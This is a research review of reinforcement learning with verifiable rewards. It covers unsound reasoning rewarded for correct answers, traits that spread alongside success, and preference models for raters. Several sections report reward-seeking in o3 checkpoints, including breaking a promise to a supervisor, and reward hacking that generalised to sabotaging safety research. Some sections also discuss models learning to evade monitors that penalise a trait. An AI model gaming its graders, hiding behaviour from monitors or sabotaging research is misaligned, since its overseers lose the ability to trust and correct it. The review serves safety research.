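The sound method gains ground while guessing keeps the average success rate low. Once the average passes 60%, the sound method falls below it and starts to lose ground. These changes happen at a different speed under GRPO, but a method still gets a negative average advantage once its success rate falls below the group's.

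The theorem describes one update at the current success rates. Wen and colleagues' conclusion that sound reasoning keeps growing requires $\beta$ to stay below $\alpha$, and they expect $\beta$ to fall during training. Here $\beta$ climbs from 29% to 77% in two rounds, because training also selects among the unsound attempts. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this kind of exception, noting that RLVR could reinforce any biases a model picked up in pretraining that happen to give right answers.

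A developer who watched only the pass rate would see nothing wrong, because the run with the shortcut scores much higher than the 60% or so at which the pass rate would otherwise have levelled off.

The 60% applies to attempts that use a sound method, including those with slips in carrying it out. If "sound" described finished attempts instead, $\alpha$ would be close to 100% almost by definition, since an accurate and complete derivation can hardly end in a wrong answer, and the theorem's condition would nearly always hold. But a model carries out any method with some rate of error, and a sound method with a 40% error rate can reach the right answer less often than a shortcut that is easy to carry out.

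Flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck rarely does so again. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) gives an example from a problem about the volume of a region in which no coordinate is negative. The model described the region as a square with corners at −8, computed an area of 256, and multiplied it by an irrelevant 1/8 to get 32, the correct answer. The same reasoning would fail on almost any other volume problem, and small variations of it would fail on this one. Its average advantage over many attempts is therefore negative, whereas a shortcut that works repeatedly has a positive average advantage.

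The evidence on faulty graders shows the same division. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) cites earlier work in which randomly flipping up to 40% of the labels did little harm to RLVR. At that rate, a right answer still passes more often than a wrong one (60% versus 40%), so the condition of Rad and colleagues holds. The paper's own experiments used systematic errors that a model could learn to trigger, and these delayed training, lowered its plateau and sometimes made it collapse.

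### Mathematical reasoning that improved

The best evidence for the optimistic side comes from competition mathematics. Researchers often measure a model by Pass@K, the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts gives the right answer. On this measure, untrained base models tend to catch up with their RLVR-trained versions when $K$ is large, which led some researchers to conclude that RLVR adds no new reasoning ability. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the base model's right answers were lucky. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if the written reasoning (the chain of thought, or CoT) is correct too. If $D$ of $G$ sampled attempts meet both conditions, the estimate for one problem is

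$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \binom{G-D}{K} \Big/ \binom{G}{K}$$

The experiment compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained with RLVR. On the 2024 and 2025 exams of AIME, an American math competition, the base model caught up on Pass@K, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every $K$ up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because that exam appeared after the base model's training data ended. On two easier benchmarks the difference was small, and on a third with many physics problems the trained model was no better.

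Wen and colleagues also repeated the training and tracked the share of correct answers that had sound reasoning. That share rose from the earliest steps on both easy and hard questions. After 180 steps, the model got most easy questions right on nearly every attempt, but a substantial fraction of those correct answers still contained flawed reasoning.

The theorem suggests why the last flaws are so persistent. Suppose sound reasoning always succeeds on an easy question, unsound reasoning succeeds 95% of the time, and 30% of attempts are unsound. The pass rate is then 98.5%, so 79% of groups of 16 attempts contain no failure and give no gradient. Training therefore barely pushes against the remaining flaws, even though nearly a third of attempts are still unsound.

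*FAPO* (2025) found a less encouraging trend. Using Qwen3-32B as the judge, it found flawed reasoning in 20–40% of right answers from various models before RL. It then used the model's accuracy on each problem as a stand-in for training progress, and the flawed share stayed near 30% as accuracy rose. This compares different problems instead of following the same ones through a run, so the measurements of Wen and colleagues are better evidence about the trend. *FAPO* also concludes that flawed successes help a model improve quickly at first and hold it back later. The three-method example has the same pattern, since a mediocre method is worth reinforcing only while most attempts are guesses.

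### Reasoning that the answer didn't need

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, asked whether the written reasoning affects the answer at all. Their first measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), cuts the reasoning off at each point and makes the model answer immediately. If $p_k$ is the probability of the model's eventual answer after $k$ of the $T$ reasoning tokens, then

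$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are (here, giving that answer or not). A score near zero means that cutting the reasoning short barely changes the answer, which suggests that the model had settled on it beforehand.

The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), uses another model, GPT-4o-mini. Any statement of the answer is deleted from the reasoning, and GPT-4o-mini then answers twice from what remains, once with the original question and once without it. The reasoning scores 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't.

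Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks, rewarding only the answer. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

This result is compatible with the theorem. If a model can answer a type of question equally well without reasoning, careful and empty reasoning have the same success rate, so the reward doesn't favor either. Yu and colleagues checked this by training the same model to answer directly. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, the model that wrote reasoning finished about 5 percentage points behind the direct one on average. On tasks where at least one score was higher, it finished 18 points ahead.

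They also tried two remedies. The first was to fine-tune the model on a few reasoning traces from a stronger model before RLVR. On eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, 64 traces were enough to raise causal importance from about 0.05 to 0.4 and sufficiency from under 0.1 to about 0.65 by the end of training. With larger sets of traces, final accuracy also rose, from about 30% to between 50% and 63%.

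The second remedy adds one of the two scores to the reward for the answer. It needs no expert traces, and rewarding one score generally improved the other without lowering accuracy. A model could inflate its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, so Yu and colleagues applied a stricter version that deletes paraphrases of the question, and the gains remained. But the added reward gives the model no information about the task, and it didn't reliably help where the model initially got almost no answers right.

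Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, found a case in which the reward clearly favored a shortcut. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two kinds of problem, each built to have exactly one best solution. The model had to choose the largest set of activities that don't overlap in time, or find the longest increasing subsequence, the most numbers that can be picked from a list, in order, so that each is larger than the one before. In both, the reward depended only on the size of the solution.

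This worked fairly well on the scheduling problems. The share of test problems where a majority vote over 256 attempts gave exactly the right set of activities rose from 0.4% to 34%. On the subsequence problems, the model stopped writing out its reasoning after a few updates. Its majority answers gave the right length on 58% of test problems but the right subsequence on only about 8%. The lists had just 5 to 16 numbers, so a model could often estimate the length from a list's general appearance. When the reward required the exact subsequence, the share of problems with the right subsequence rose to 42%.

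A small reward for keeping the reasoning format made the responses longer again, but the subsequences stayed poor, so long reasoning is not a reliable sign that a model is using it.

Alam and Rastogi also showed that simple features of a list predict the trained model's answers well ($R^2 = 0.74$, where 1 is a perfect prediction) but don't predict the untrained model's at all. They read this as a sign that the trained model uses heuristics. This is weaker evidence than the missing subsequences, because some of the features come close to computing the correct length. A model with a sound method would therefore be predictable too. The model that had to give the exact subsequence was slightly more predictable, with an $R^2$ of 0.78.

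### Lucky answers that didn't spread

If luck averages out, a model should fail to improve on some problems even though it is sometimes rewarded for bad reasoning on them. Chen and colleagues found many such problems. They trained three models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on mathematics and looked at the problems that each model initially solved less than 10% of the time. On 17% to 30% of these, the model's success rate stayed below 10% in all three repetitions of the training, even though it had produced some right answers along the way.

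GPT-5-mini scored the reasoning behind right answers from 0 to 5. It gave lower scores on the unlearned problems than on hard problems that the model learned, and the difference grew during training. The updates from right answers to the unlearned problems also had little in common with the updates from other problems, or even with each other. One would expect this if each success had its own accidental cause.

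Chen and colleagues replayed earlier right answers so that every group contained one, increased the group size to 64, and fine-tuned the smallest model on right answers from a larger one. The models still didn't learn the problems they had previously failed to learn. A lack of rewarded attempts, which explains part of the slow learning in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, therefore can't fully explain these failures.

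This is less reassuring when training runs for longer. In the study, longer training made the reward on some of the unlearned problems jump while performance on the validation problems fell, probably because the model had memorised the answers. If a run shows the same problem often enough, the model can get it right nearly 100% of the time by remembering the answer, so it can learn to repeat an answer it first reached by luck.

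### How far to trust a judge of reasoning

All of these results depend on some way of telling sound reasoning from unsound. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, had mathematics graduate students do it. Their dataset, MathOlympiadEval, includes 146 competition problems with a definite answer, each with a solution from DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ-32B, two models trained with outcome rewards. The answer was right in 80.1% of cases and the reasoning was sound in 39.7%. From their percentages one can work out how often unsound reasoning succeeded:

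| Source of problems | Solutions | Sound, with right answer | Unsound, with right answer | Success rate of unsound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese olympiad preliminaries | 59 | 28 | 24 | 77% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 0 | 13 | 42% |
| OpenMathReasoning | 56 | 30 | 22 | 85% |
| All | 146 | 58 | 59 | 67% |

Only half of the right answers had sound reasoning behind them. That doesn't show that training made the reasoning worse, because the study has no measurements from before training. Every sound solution reached the right answer, so the theorem's condition holds for two of the three sources, though by only 15 percentage points for OpenMathReasoning. On the International Mathematical Olympiad problems there was no sound solution at all. If that is also true of a whole group of attempts, GRPO has no sound reasoning to reinforce, and all its positive advantages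 go to flawed attempts. (The text of the study gives 57.7% as the flawed share for OpenMathReasoning, but according to its table this is the share of right answers with sound reasoning.)

Guo and colleagues then tested AI judges against the human verdicts. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of flawed solutions that a judge catches with the share of its rejections that are correct. QwQ-32B scored 52.9 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.3 when they read each solution once. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a judge that rejected all 146 of the solutions above without reading them would score 75. The lowest score came from a judge that had written some of the solutions. Checking each solution step by step against a list of error types raised QwQ-32B's score to 74.3. Newer models are much better at mathematics, so these scores are mainly a reason to be wary of weak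 judges and of models that grade their own work.

The CoT-Pass@K results rest on a judge model with only 8 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues ran it three times on each piece of reasoning and reported separate results for reasoning that any, most or all of the runs accepted. They also checked difficult cases by hand. Repetition removes random mistakes but not mistakes that all three runs share. If the judge sometimes accepts flawed reasoning, the base model will almost certainly get credit for some lucky answers among 1,024 attempts. That should close its gap with the trained model and so work against the paper's conclusion. It would be more worrying if the judge rejected sound but terse solutions from the base model, because that would widen the gap.

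The quality scores in the unlearnability study also come from a single AI judge, but the finding that those problems stayed unsolved doesn't depend on it. Alam and Rastogi needed no judge because a program can check a subsequence exactly. Causal importance doesn't need one either. Sufficiency uses a second model, but only to answer questions, and Yu and colleagues report that the choice of a strong model made little difference. Neither causal importance nor sufficiency measures soundness, and reasoning that leads clearly to a wrong answer can score well on both.

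Even a perfect judge could assess only what the model wrote, and a poor trace doesn't always mean a poor method. In the scheduling task, models often began with a list of the activities, supposedly sorted by finishing time, which is the first step of the standard solution. After training with a reward for the exact schedule, the majority answer was exactly right on 72% of test problems, but only about 2% of the written lists were in the right order. So the model wasn't relying on that list to find the schedule.

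New tasks where the suspected shortcut would fail can separate the two possibilities. A model that still succeeds has a method it didn't write down. This is good enough if only the results matter, but not if someone plans to supervise the model by reading its reasoning.

### Estimating success rates before training

The three-method example suggests a check that a developer can run on the starting model:

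1. Sample many attempts at each of a few hundred training tasks, and grade them exactly as the training run will.
2. Sort the attempts by method, without looking at which ones passed. A judge that knows the result will tend to call successful attempts sound, which creates a difference in success rates where none exists.
3. Compare the success rates of the methods within each task, as GRPO does. Give the most weight to tasks on which the model uses both methods.
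4. If an unacceptable method succeeds more often than the sound one, change the tasks or the grader until it doesn't, and only then start training.

Large differences take few attempts to detect. Telling a 95% success rate from a 60% one takes about 20 attempts of each kind, by the formula used earlier for the refund task. If the model uses the shortcut a tenth of the time, getting 20 shortcut attempts takes about 200 attempts in total.

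Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested a prediction of this kind in *Honesty Is a Race*. In one of their tasks, a model must decide whether a program has a bug. The answer "correct" always earns a reward $b$, even when the program is buggy and the answer is a bluff. The answer "buggy" earns $r$ only if the model supplies an input that makes the program go wrong. If the untrained model finds such an input in a fraction $p$ of its tries, trying earns $pr$ on average, and honesty should survive training if $pr/b$ is greater than 1.

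The test covered seven conditions, using logic puzzles, programs and school mathematics. No run with a ratio above 1 ended with the model bluffing almost all the time. The rule was less accurate just below 1. On one set of logic puzzles, all four runs at a ratio of 0.95 became mostly honest again after an early drop in honesty, because practice had raised the success rate of honest tries from 77% to about 86%. In a control version that rewarded honest tries at random, at the model's original success rate, all nine runs below the threshold collapsed into bluffing. A sound method that is slightly behind can therefore still win if training improves it before it disappears.

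Success rates also didn't predict the course of a run. In the programming task at a ratio of 1.25, honesty fell almost to zero before it began to recover. Training on correct programs was teaching the model to answer "correct", and this carried over to the buggy ones. At a ratio of 3, the effect carried over from buggy programs to correct ones, and after 100 steps two models recognised only about half of the correct programs as correct, down from 80% and 74%. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore suggest starting with a large reward for the honest method and lowering it once the model's success rate has risen.

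Developers can't replace the check by studying the rewards during training. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the record of prompts, attempts and rewards looks statistically the same whether all the accepted attempts are correct or some are not. To find out which is true, developers need information from outside the grader, such as a person's review of a sample of accepted attempts.

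A developer should also repeat that review during the run, because the starting model may use the most dangerous shortcut very rarely. If the shortcut appears once in 1,000 attempts, a sample of 500 has a 61% chance of missing it. Alam and Rastogi's small training runs each generated about 246,000 attempts. A run of that size would include such a shortcut roughly 250 times even if its frequency never increased, and each success would make the next one more likely.

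## Tracking behaviour that spreads alongside success

The shortcuts above spread because they work. A habit that contributes nothing to the result can also spread if it tends to appear in attempts that pass for other reasons. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call this trait hitchhiking and compare it to breeding animals. When the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes only for tameness, they also developed floppy ears and curled tails within a few generations.

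### An apology that changes nothing

Suppose a model attempts the refund task 100 times. In half the attempts it double-checks the amount before paying, and 90% of these pass, compared with 30% of the rest. Some attempts end with a long apology to the customer, which has no effect on the database. The model apologises this way more often when it has double-checked the amount, perhaps because it originally learned both habits from the same kind of text.

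| | Careful, apology | Careful, no apology | Careless, apology | Careless, no apology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 30 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Pass rate | 90% | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| Passed | 27 | 18 | 3 | 12 |

Within each group, careful and careless, attempts with an apology pass as often as those without. But 30 of the 60 passing attempts contain an apology, compared with 40 of all 100 attempts. If the developer fine-tunes the model on the passing attempts and it imitates them perfectly, the share of attempts with an apology rises from 40% to 50%.

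### The selection term of the Price equation

Soubki and colleagues measure this kind of change with an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. Let $s(x,a)$ be the amount of some trait in output $a$ to prompt $x$. Here it is 1 if the attempt contains an apology and 0 if it doesn't. The trait level $T_t$ is the average of $s$ over everything the model might produce at training step $t$. An update makes some outputs more likely and others less likely, by a factor

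$$\omega_t(x,a) = \frac{\Pr_{t+1}(x,a)}{\Pr_t(x,a)}$$

The new trait level is the old average with each output weighted by this factor, so $T_{t+1} = \mathbb{E}_t[\omega_t s]$. The factor itself averages 1, because the probabilities sum to 1 both before and after the update. Therefore

$$\Delta T_t = \mathbb{E}_t[\omega_t s] - \mathbb{E}_t[s] = \mathbb{E}_t[\omega_t s] - \mathbb{E}_t[\omega_t]\,\mathbb{E}_t[s] = \text{Cov}_t(\omega_t, s)$$

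The change in the trait's average equals the trait's covariance with the reweighting. In the refund example, fine-tuning multiplies the share of careful attempts by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 and the share of careless ones by 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. The weighted average is 0.30 × 1.5 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.50, up 0.10 from the original 0.40.

Price's full equation has a second term, for changes in the trait score of the same output. That term is zero for traits visible in the text, such as whether it contains an apology, because the same text gets the same score whichever version of the model wrote it. The term can matter for traits that researchers measure inside the network, because training may change how the model represents a concept.

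With further rounds of fine-tuning, the share of attempts that contain an apology rises from 50% to 56% and then 59%, approaching the 60% found among careful attempts. Once nearly every attempt is careful, apologies are no more common in passing attempts than in failing ones, so the covariance disappears.

A real network could end up apologising in more than 60% of attempts. Attempts with an apology pass 75% of the time and the rest pass 50% of the time, so GRPO gives apologies an average advantage of +0.31 and other endings −0.20. This difference doesn't matter if the model takes full account of what it has already done in an attempt, because both endings get the same reward after careful work. If it takes only partial account, it learns to apologise more in general. A developer can check this by measuring the share of careful attempts that include an apology. If that share stays near 60%,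 apologies are spreading only because careful work is. If it keeps rising, training is probably reinforcing the apology itself.

### From a table of actions to a language model

Soubki and colleagues began with a simulated policy that had 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. A hidden quality score determined how likely each action was to earn a reward. They gave some actions a trait that was correlated with quality but had no effect on the reward. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. The equation had to match these changes exactly because it is an identity, so the simulation is more useful for showing that the same reward can make a trait more or less common, depending on whether the trait accompanies high or low quality.

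They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic such as (36 + 22) × 6. Except in a control condition, each prompt included a hint from a user, such as "My guess is B." The hints were correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct.

To measure how much the model relied on hints, the researchers gave it 512 test questions, each with two different wrong hints. They counted how often it chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested that answer, and subtracted how often it chose the same answer when the hint suggested another. A model that ignores hints scores 0, even if it always picks the same letter, and a model that always copies them scores 1.

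After 100 updates, the models trained with hints that were correct at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. In the 10%, 25% and no-hint conditions, changing the hint had almost no effect. The summed covariances came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

Following hints was useful in this task, though. Responses could have at most 16 tokens, which left almost no room for calculation. Copying a hint that is right half the time beats guessing among four options, which is right 25% of the time. The habit of following *wrong* hints spread without earning any reward, since the model couldn't tell wrong hints from right ones without solving the problem. The experiment is therefore more like the shortcut that outperforms a sound method than the apology. Less reliable hints in training would remove the incentive, as they did in the 25% condition.

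The estimated changes closely matched the measured ones, but this may not hold for long agent tasks. The factor $\omega$ for a complete output is the product of its tokens' factors, so if an update makes each token 0.1% more likely, a 10,000-token trajectory becomes about 22,000 times as likely. A few extreme values would then dominate the covariance. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way to account for changes that have already happened, because calculating $\omega$ requires the updated model. A developer who has that model can sample from it and count the trait directly.

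### Forecasting from the starting model

A forecast needs something a developer can measure before the update. For fine-tuning on passing attempts, success rates are enough. Under the rule behind the three-method example, which biologists call the replicator equation, the apologies' share rises from 40% to 40% × 0.75/0.6 = 50%, the same result as before.

Such a forecast would be most useful before an expensive run. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes four weeks of reinforcement learning that produced more than 100 million attempts.

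The replicator equation can't predict a behaviour that the starting model never shows, because a share of zero stays at zero. It also treats success rates as fixed, whereas practice can improve a method that starts out slightly behind, as happened with the honest answers in Bottman and Oblomkov's logic puzzles. The equation describes one set of tasks, so it can't predict a habit that the model learns on one task and carries over to another.

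In a further experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on school mathematics and tracked 15 internal features, patterns of activity that a separate network had extracted from the model. Features that initially accompanied right answers generally became more active, and those that accompanied wrong answers became less active. Most of this change happened within three to five updates, while accuracy continued to improve. The correlations at the start of training therefore predicted the direction of the change but not its size or duration.

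### Attention to the grader

An apology spreads only while it happens to accompany success, but working out what the grader wants and providing it directly produces good labels. Researchers call this *reward-seeking*. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes it from reward hacking, which means earning a high reward through actions the designers didn't intend. An agent can hack a reward without any concept of a grader, like the game-playing agent that collected points by spinning its boat in circles. A model can also be reward-seeking without hacking. It might consider writing code that passes only the known tests, conclude that a grader would probably notice, and solve the task properly for that reason.

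In such cases, reward-seeking looks the same as good behaviour. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about their graders. They fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, for example, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, and in the other set these preferences were reversed. Any difference in how the two copies then behave on the same task shows how much the model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader wants. Writing the grader's preference into the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model might recognise the test or disbelieve the claim.

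The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this method to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers, the difference between the copies changed little over training. This suggests that later checkpoints were more sensitive to graders specifically, not just more easily influenced by documents.

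In one test, the model had to either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to complete a task. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time if the documents described a grader that rewarded task completion, and 24% of the time if the grader rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%. Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate of broken promises, so the documents may have made honesty more salient. The increase in the gap from 16 to 78 percentage points is therefore better evidence than any single rate.

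The trend was stronger on some evaluations than others, and it comes from one model's training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and didn't find it. So RLVR doesn't always produce reward-seeking. The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to show why the results differed.

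### Why more varied training could favour it

A mathematical model in the essay *Physics of RL* offers one explanation of when reward-seeking takes over. The model adds to a replicator equation the assumptions that each approach to a task improves with practice and that practice in one environment partly carries over to similar ones. A trick for one kind of task helps only with that kind, but asking what the grader will check can help in every environment. Reward-seeking therefore improves with practice in all of them, and if training is diverse enough, it can take over even if it was very rare at first.

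This result depends on two assumptions that the essay calls possibly unrealistic, namely that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and that it carries over at least as well as ordinary skills do. The second is open to doubt. One reader replied that arithmetic also generalises well, even though it has nothing to do with graders. General competence might benefit from variety as much as reward-seeking does.

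Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) addresses the broader question of which training pressures make any given trait more common. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes these pressures quantitatively, so researchers can test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. Van der Weij and colleagues checked the framework on multiple training pipelines and models.

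*Physics of RL* suggests that variety favours reward-seeking, which would complicate a remedy from earlier sections. Varied tasks expose shortcuts that work only in some of them. For example, if the refund tasks include ineligible customers, a model that skips the eligibility check will fail some of them. But a model that correctly anticipates each grader will pass them all. More variety can therefore remove narrow shortcuts while strengthening the habit of looking for what the grader will accept. Højmark and colleagues similarly argue that if a reward-seeking model always predicts its grader correctly, training never gives it a lower reward than a well-intentioned one.

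### When learned cheating spreads to other tasks

The replicator equation would also miss a behaviour that appears on tasks where nobody gave a reward. Anthropic researchers studied such a case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's real training. It learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in situations unlike the training tasks, for example by trying to sabotage safety research, although the rewards had never covered sabotage.

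Højmark and colleagues found a related effect in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Reversing the documents about the grader shifted the original model's behaviour in the grader's favour by an average of 33 percentage points, compared with 86 points in a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests.

In the Anthropic study, researchers also tried inoculation prompting, which meant telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. This result suggests that the generalisation depends partly on whether the model learns the cheating as a violation of its instructions. But Højmark and colleagues cite later work in which models trained this way still generalised in undesirable ways.

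### How much a better label would change

The Price equation holds for any training method and any kind of label. Whether step labels would stop a trait from spreading depends on why the trait spreads.

Step labels would only partly solve the problem with the apology. They could reward the double-check and give the apology nothing, so the apology would no longer share the credit for careful work. But the model tends to apologise after careful work, so apologies would still become more common as careful attempts did. To prevent that, the developer would have to discourage the apology itself.

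In the arithmetic task, the whole response was a single letter in a pair of tags. There was only one step to judge, so any reward for correct answers would have favoured following reliable hints.

The cheating in Anthropic's study spread because the graders accepted it, so the labels did not reflect it. A step label that rejected the cheating would have prevented the reward, but so would a better test of the final result or a single overall verdict from a judge who noticed the cheating and penalized it, so the number of labels per trajectory matters less here than what they cover.

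Reward-seeking is the hardest behaviour to attribute to whole-trajectory labels. A model can try to anticipate what a scorer wants whether the scorer judges its steps or its result, and models do learn to game step scores. Højmark and colleagues didn't compare different kinds of label, so their study can't show whether step labels would have produced more or less reward-seeking.

### Watching untargeted traits during a run

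A developer can monitor a trait by running the same prompts on checkpoints throughout the run and scoring the outputs the same way each time. Soubki and colleagues did this every five updates. The prompts should include situations unlike the training tasks, since the sabotage in Anthropic's study would not have shown up in the training rewards. Pairs of prompts that differ in one detail, like the two wrong hints, give a clearer measurement than a raw count because they show whether that detail changes the model's behaviour.

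Detecting a change in a rare trait requires a large sample. The formula used earlier for the refund task gives about 290 outputs per checkpoint to detect a rise from 20% to 30%, and about 1,140 to detect a rise from 2% to 4%.

The training batches can provide an earlier warning with almost no extra work. Within each task, the developer compares the average advantage of attempts that have a trait with that of attempts that don't. If the average is persistently higher for attempts with the trait, the trait is likely to spread, even if it is still rare. Repeating the comparison among attempts that use the same method helps show whether the trait itself earns the reward or only accompanies something that does.

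It also helps to log the parts of the reward separately. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, gives an example from a version trained for office-style knowledge work. Its task reward rose from 69.3% to 80.3% before penalties, and from 58.9% to 80.2% after them. About half of the 21.3-point gain after penalties therefore came from avoiding penalties rather than completing more tasks. The developers also tracked trajectory length and the share of trajectories with at least one invalid tool call. Their average reward excluded overlong attempts, so readers of such a curve need to know how many attempts it leaves out.

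Reading the model's reasoning can reveal reward-seeking but probably misses some cases. On tests designed to detect reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints mentioned graders in 30–32% of transcripts and acted to please them in 39–42%. The paired-document method doesn't depend on what the model writes, but each comparison requires fine-tuning two copies of a checkpoint, so it is more practical at a few points in a run than after every update. A developer could also measure the model's internal activity. Soubki and colleagues kept their measurements comparable by freezing the layers they measured, which they admit may be impractical in a real run. Without frozen layers, a developer would have to recalibrate the measurement as training changes the model.

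Once a trait starts to spread, developers can subtract a penalty for it from the reward, as Soubki and colleagues suggest, but the model may learn to avoid detection instead. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) tested an alternative in which flagged attempts update only a separate set of parameters, which the developer deletes after training. This prevented both cheating that the monitors could detect and cheating they couldn't, though only in small models with simple monitors. A developer who uses a penalty should keep a second measure of the same trait out of the reward. If the penalised measure falls and the second one doesn't, the model has probably learned to hide the trait.

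## Deciding what the rater or judge should see

Two people comparing refund attempts A and B can disagree without either being wrong. One judges the results and calls the attempts equal, because both paid an eligible customer $40. The other judges the decisions and prefers A, because it looked up the delivery date. The label doesn't record which of these was judged, so a training algorithm has to treat each label as one or the other. Some labels may also come from people or AI judges who never saw the lookup.

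### Preferences about results and preferences about decisions

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compared two models of what a preference expresses. Both apply to a segment, meaning a run of consecutive steps that may be a short clip or a complete trajectory. Under the *partial return* model, people tend to choose the segment $\tau$ that collected more reward:

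$$P(\tau_1 \text{ preferred to } \tau_2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t r_t(\tau_1) - \sum_t r_t(\tau_2)\Big)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula. Most work on RLHF makes this assumption, including Christiano and colleagues' study of video clips.

Under the *regret* model, people tend to choose the segment that departed less from the best available decisions:

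$$\text{regret}(\tau) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big] \qquad P(\tau_1 \text{ preferred to } \tau_2) = \sigma\big(\text{regret}(\tau_2) - \text{regret}(\tau_1)\big)$$

$V^*(s)$ is the average reward still to come from state $s$ if the agent makes the best decision at every step. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the average if the agent takes action $a$ first and makes the best decisions after that. The two are equal when $a$ is the best action, so that action adds no regret even if the outcome is bad.

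Suppose a safe option pays 0, while a bet wins 9 or loses 10 with equal probability. The bet loses 0.5 on average, so taking it has a regret of 0.5 even when it wins.

| Comparison (prize of 9) | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Winning bet or safe option | bet, over 99.9% | safe option, 62% |
| Losing bet or safe option | safe option, over 99.9% | safe option, 62% |
| Winning bet or losing bet | winning bet, over 99.9% | 50% each |

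If the prize rises to 11, the bet becomes the better decision, and people who follow the regret model start to favour it. Under partial return, the order stays the same. If people followed that model without random error, we could not learn from any number of comparisons whether the bet was worth taking. Random error helps in principle, because people make fewer mistakes when the gap is larger. But under the model they would choose the safe option over a winning bet only about once in 8,100 comparisons with a prize of 9 and once in 60,000 with a prize of 11, so the difference would be very hard to measure.

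For complete trajectories that start from the same state, the two models can make different predictions only when chance affects the result, as it did in attempt B. If one customer in eleven is ineligible and the agent does everything else correctly, skipping the check has a regret of 1/11, while A and B have the same partial return.

With short clips, the models can differ even when luck plays no part. Knox and colleagues describe one car speeding towards a wall it hasn't yet hit, and another that avoids a crash with only a scrape. The first has collected more reward so far, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

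### What people preferred in a delivery game

To see which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught volunteers a game in which a van crosses a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50, with small costs and bonuses along the way. The volunteers then compared pairs of short segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

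They scored each model by its average loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the choices people made. Guessing 50% every time gives a loss of 0.69. Partial return had a loss of 0.62 and regret had 0.57, which means they typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 54% and 57%, respectively. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual choices well.

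The regret model also needed less data. When the researchers fitted rewards to batches of roughly 20 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the other model. With batches of about 180 or more, both models always did.

Nothing in this game depended on chance, so the data can't show whether people forgive bad luck or discount good luck. The data do show that people consider where a segment leads as well as what it has collected. This finding is more relevant to clips than to finished trajectories.

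### Reading one kind of preference as the other

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, asked what happens when people judge decisions but the algorithm assumes they judge results. The algorithm then learns something close to the optimal advantage, $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, and uses it as a reward. The optimal advantage is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for the others.

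The mistake is harmless if the algorithm learns these values exactly, because advantages can safely serve as step rewards, as Jia and colleagues also proved.

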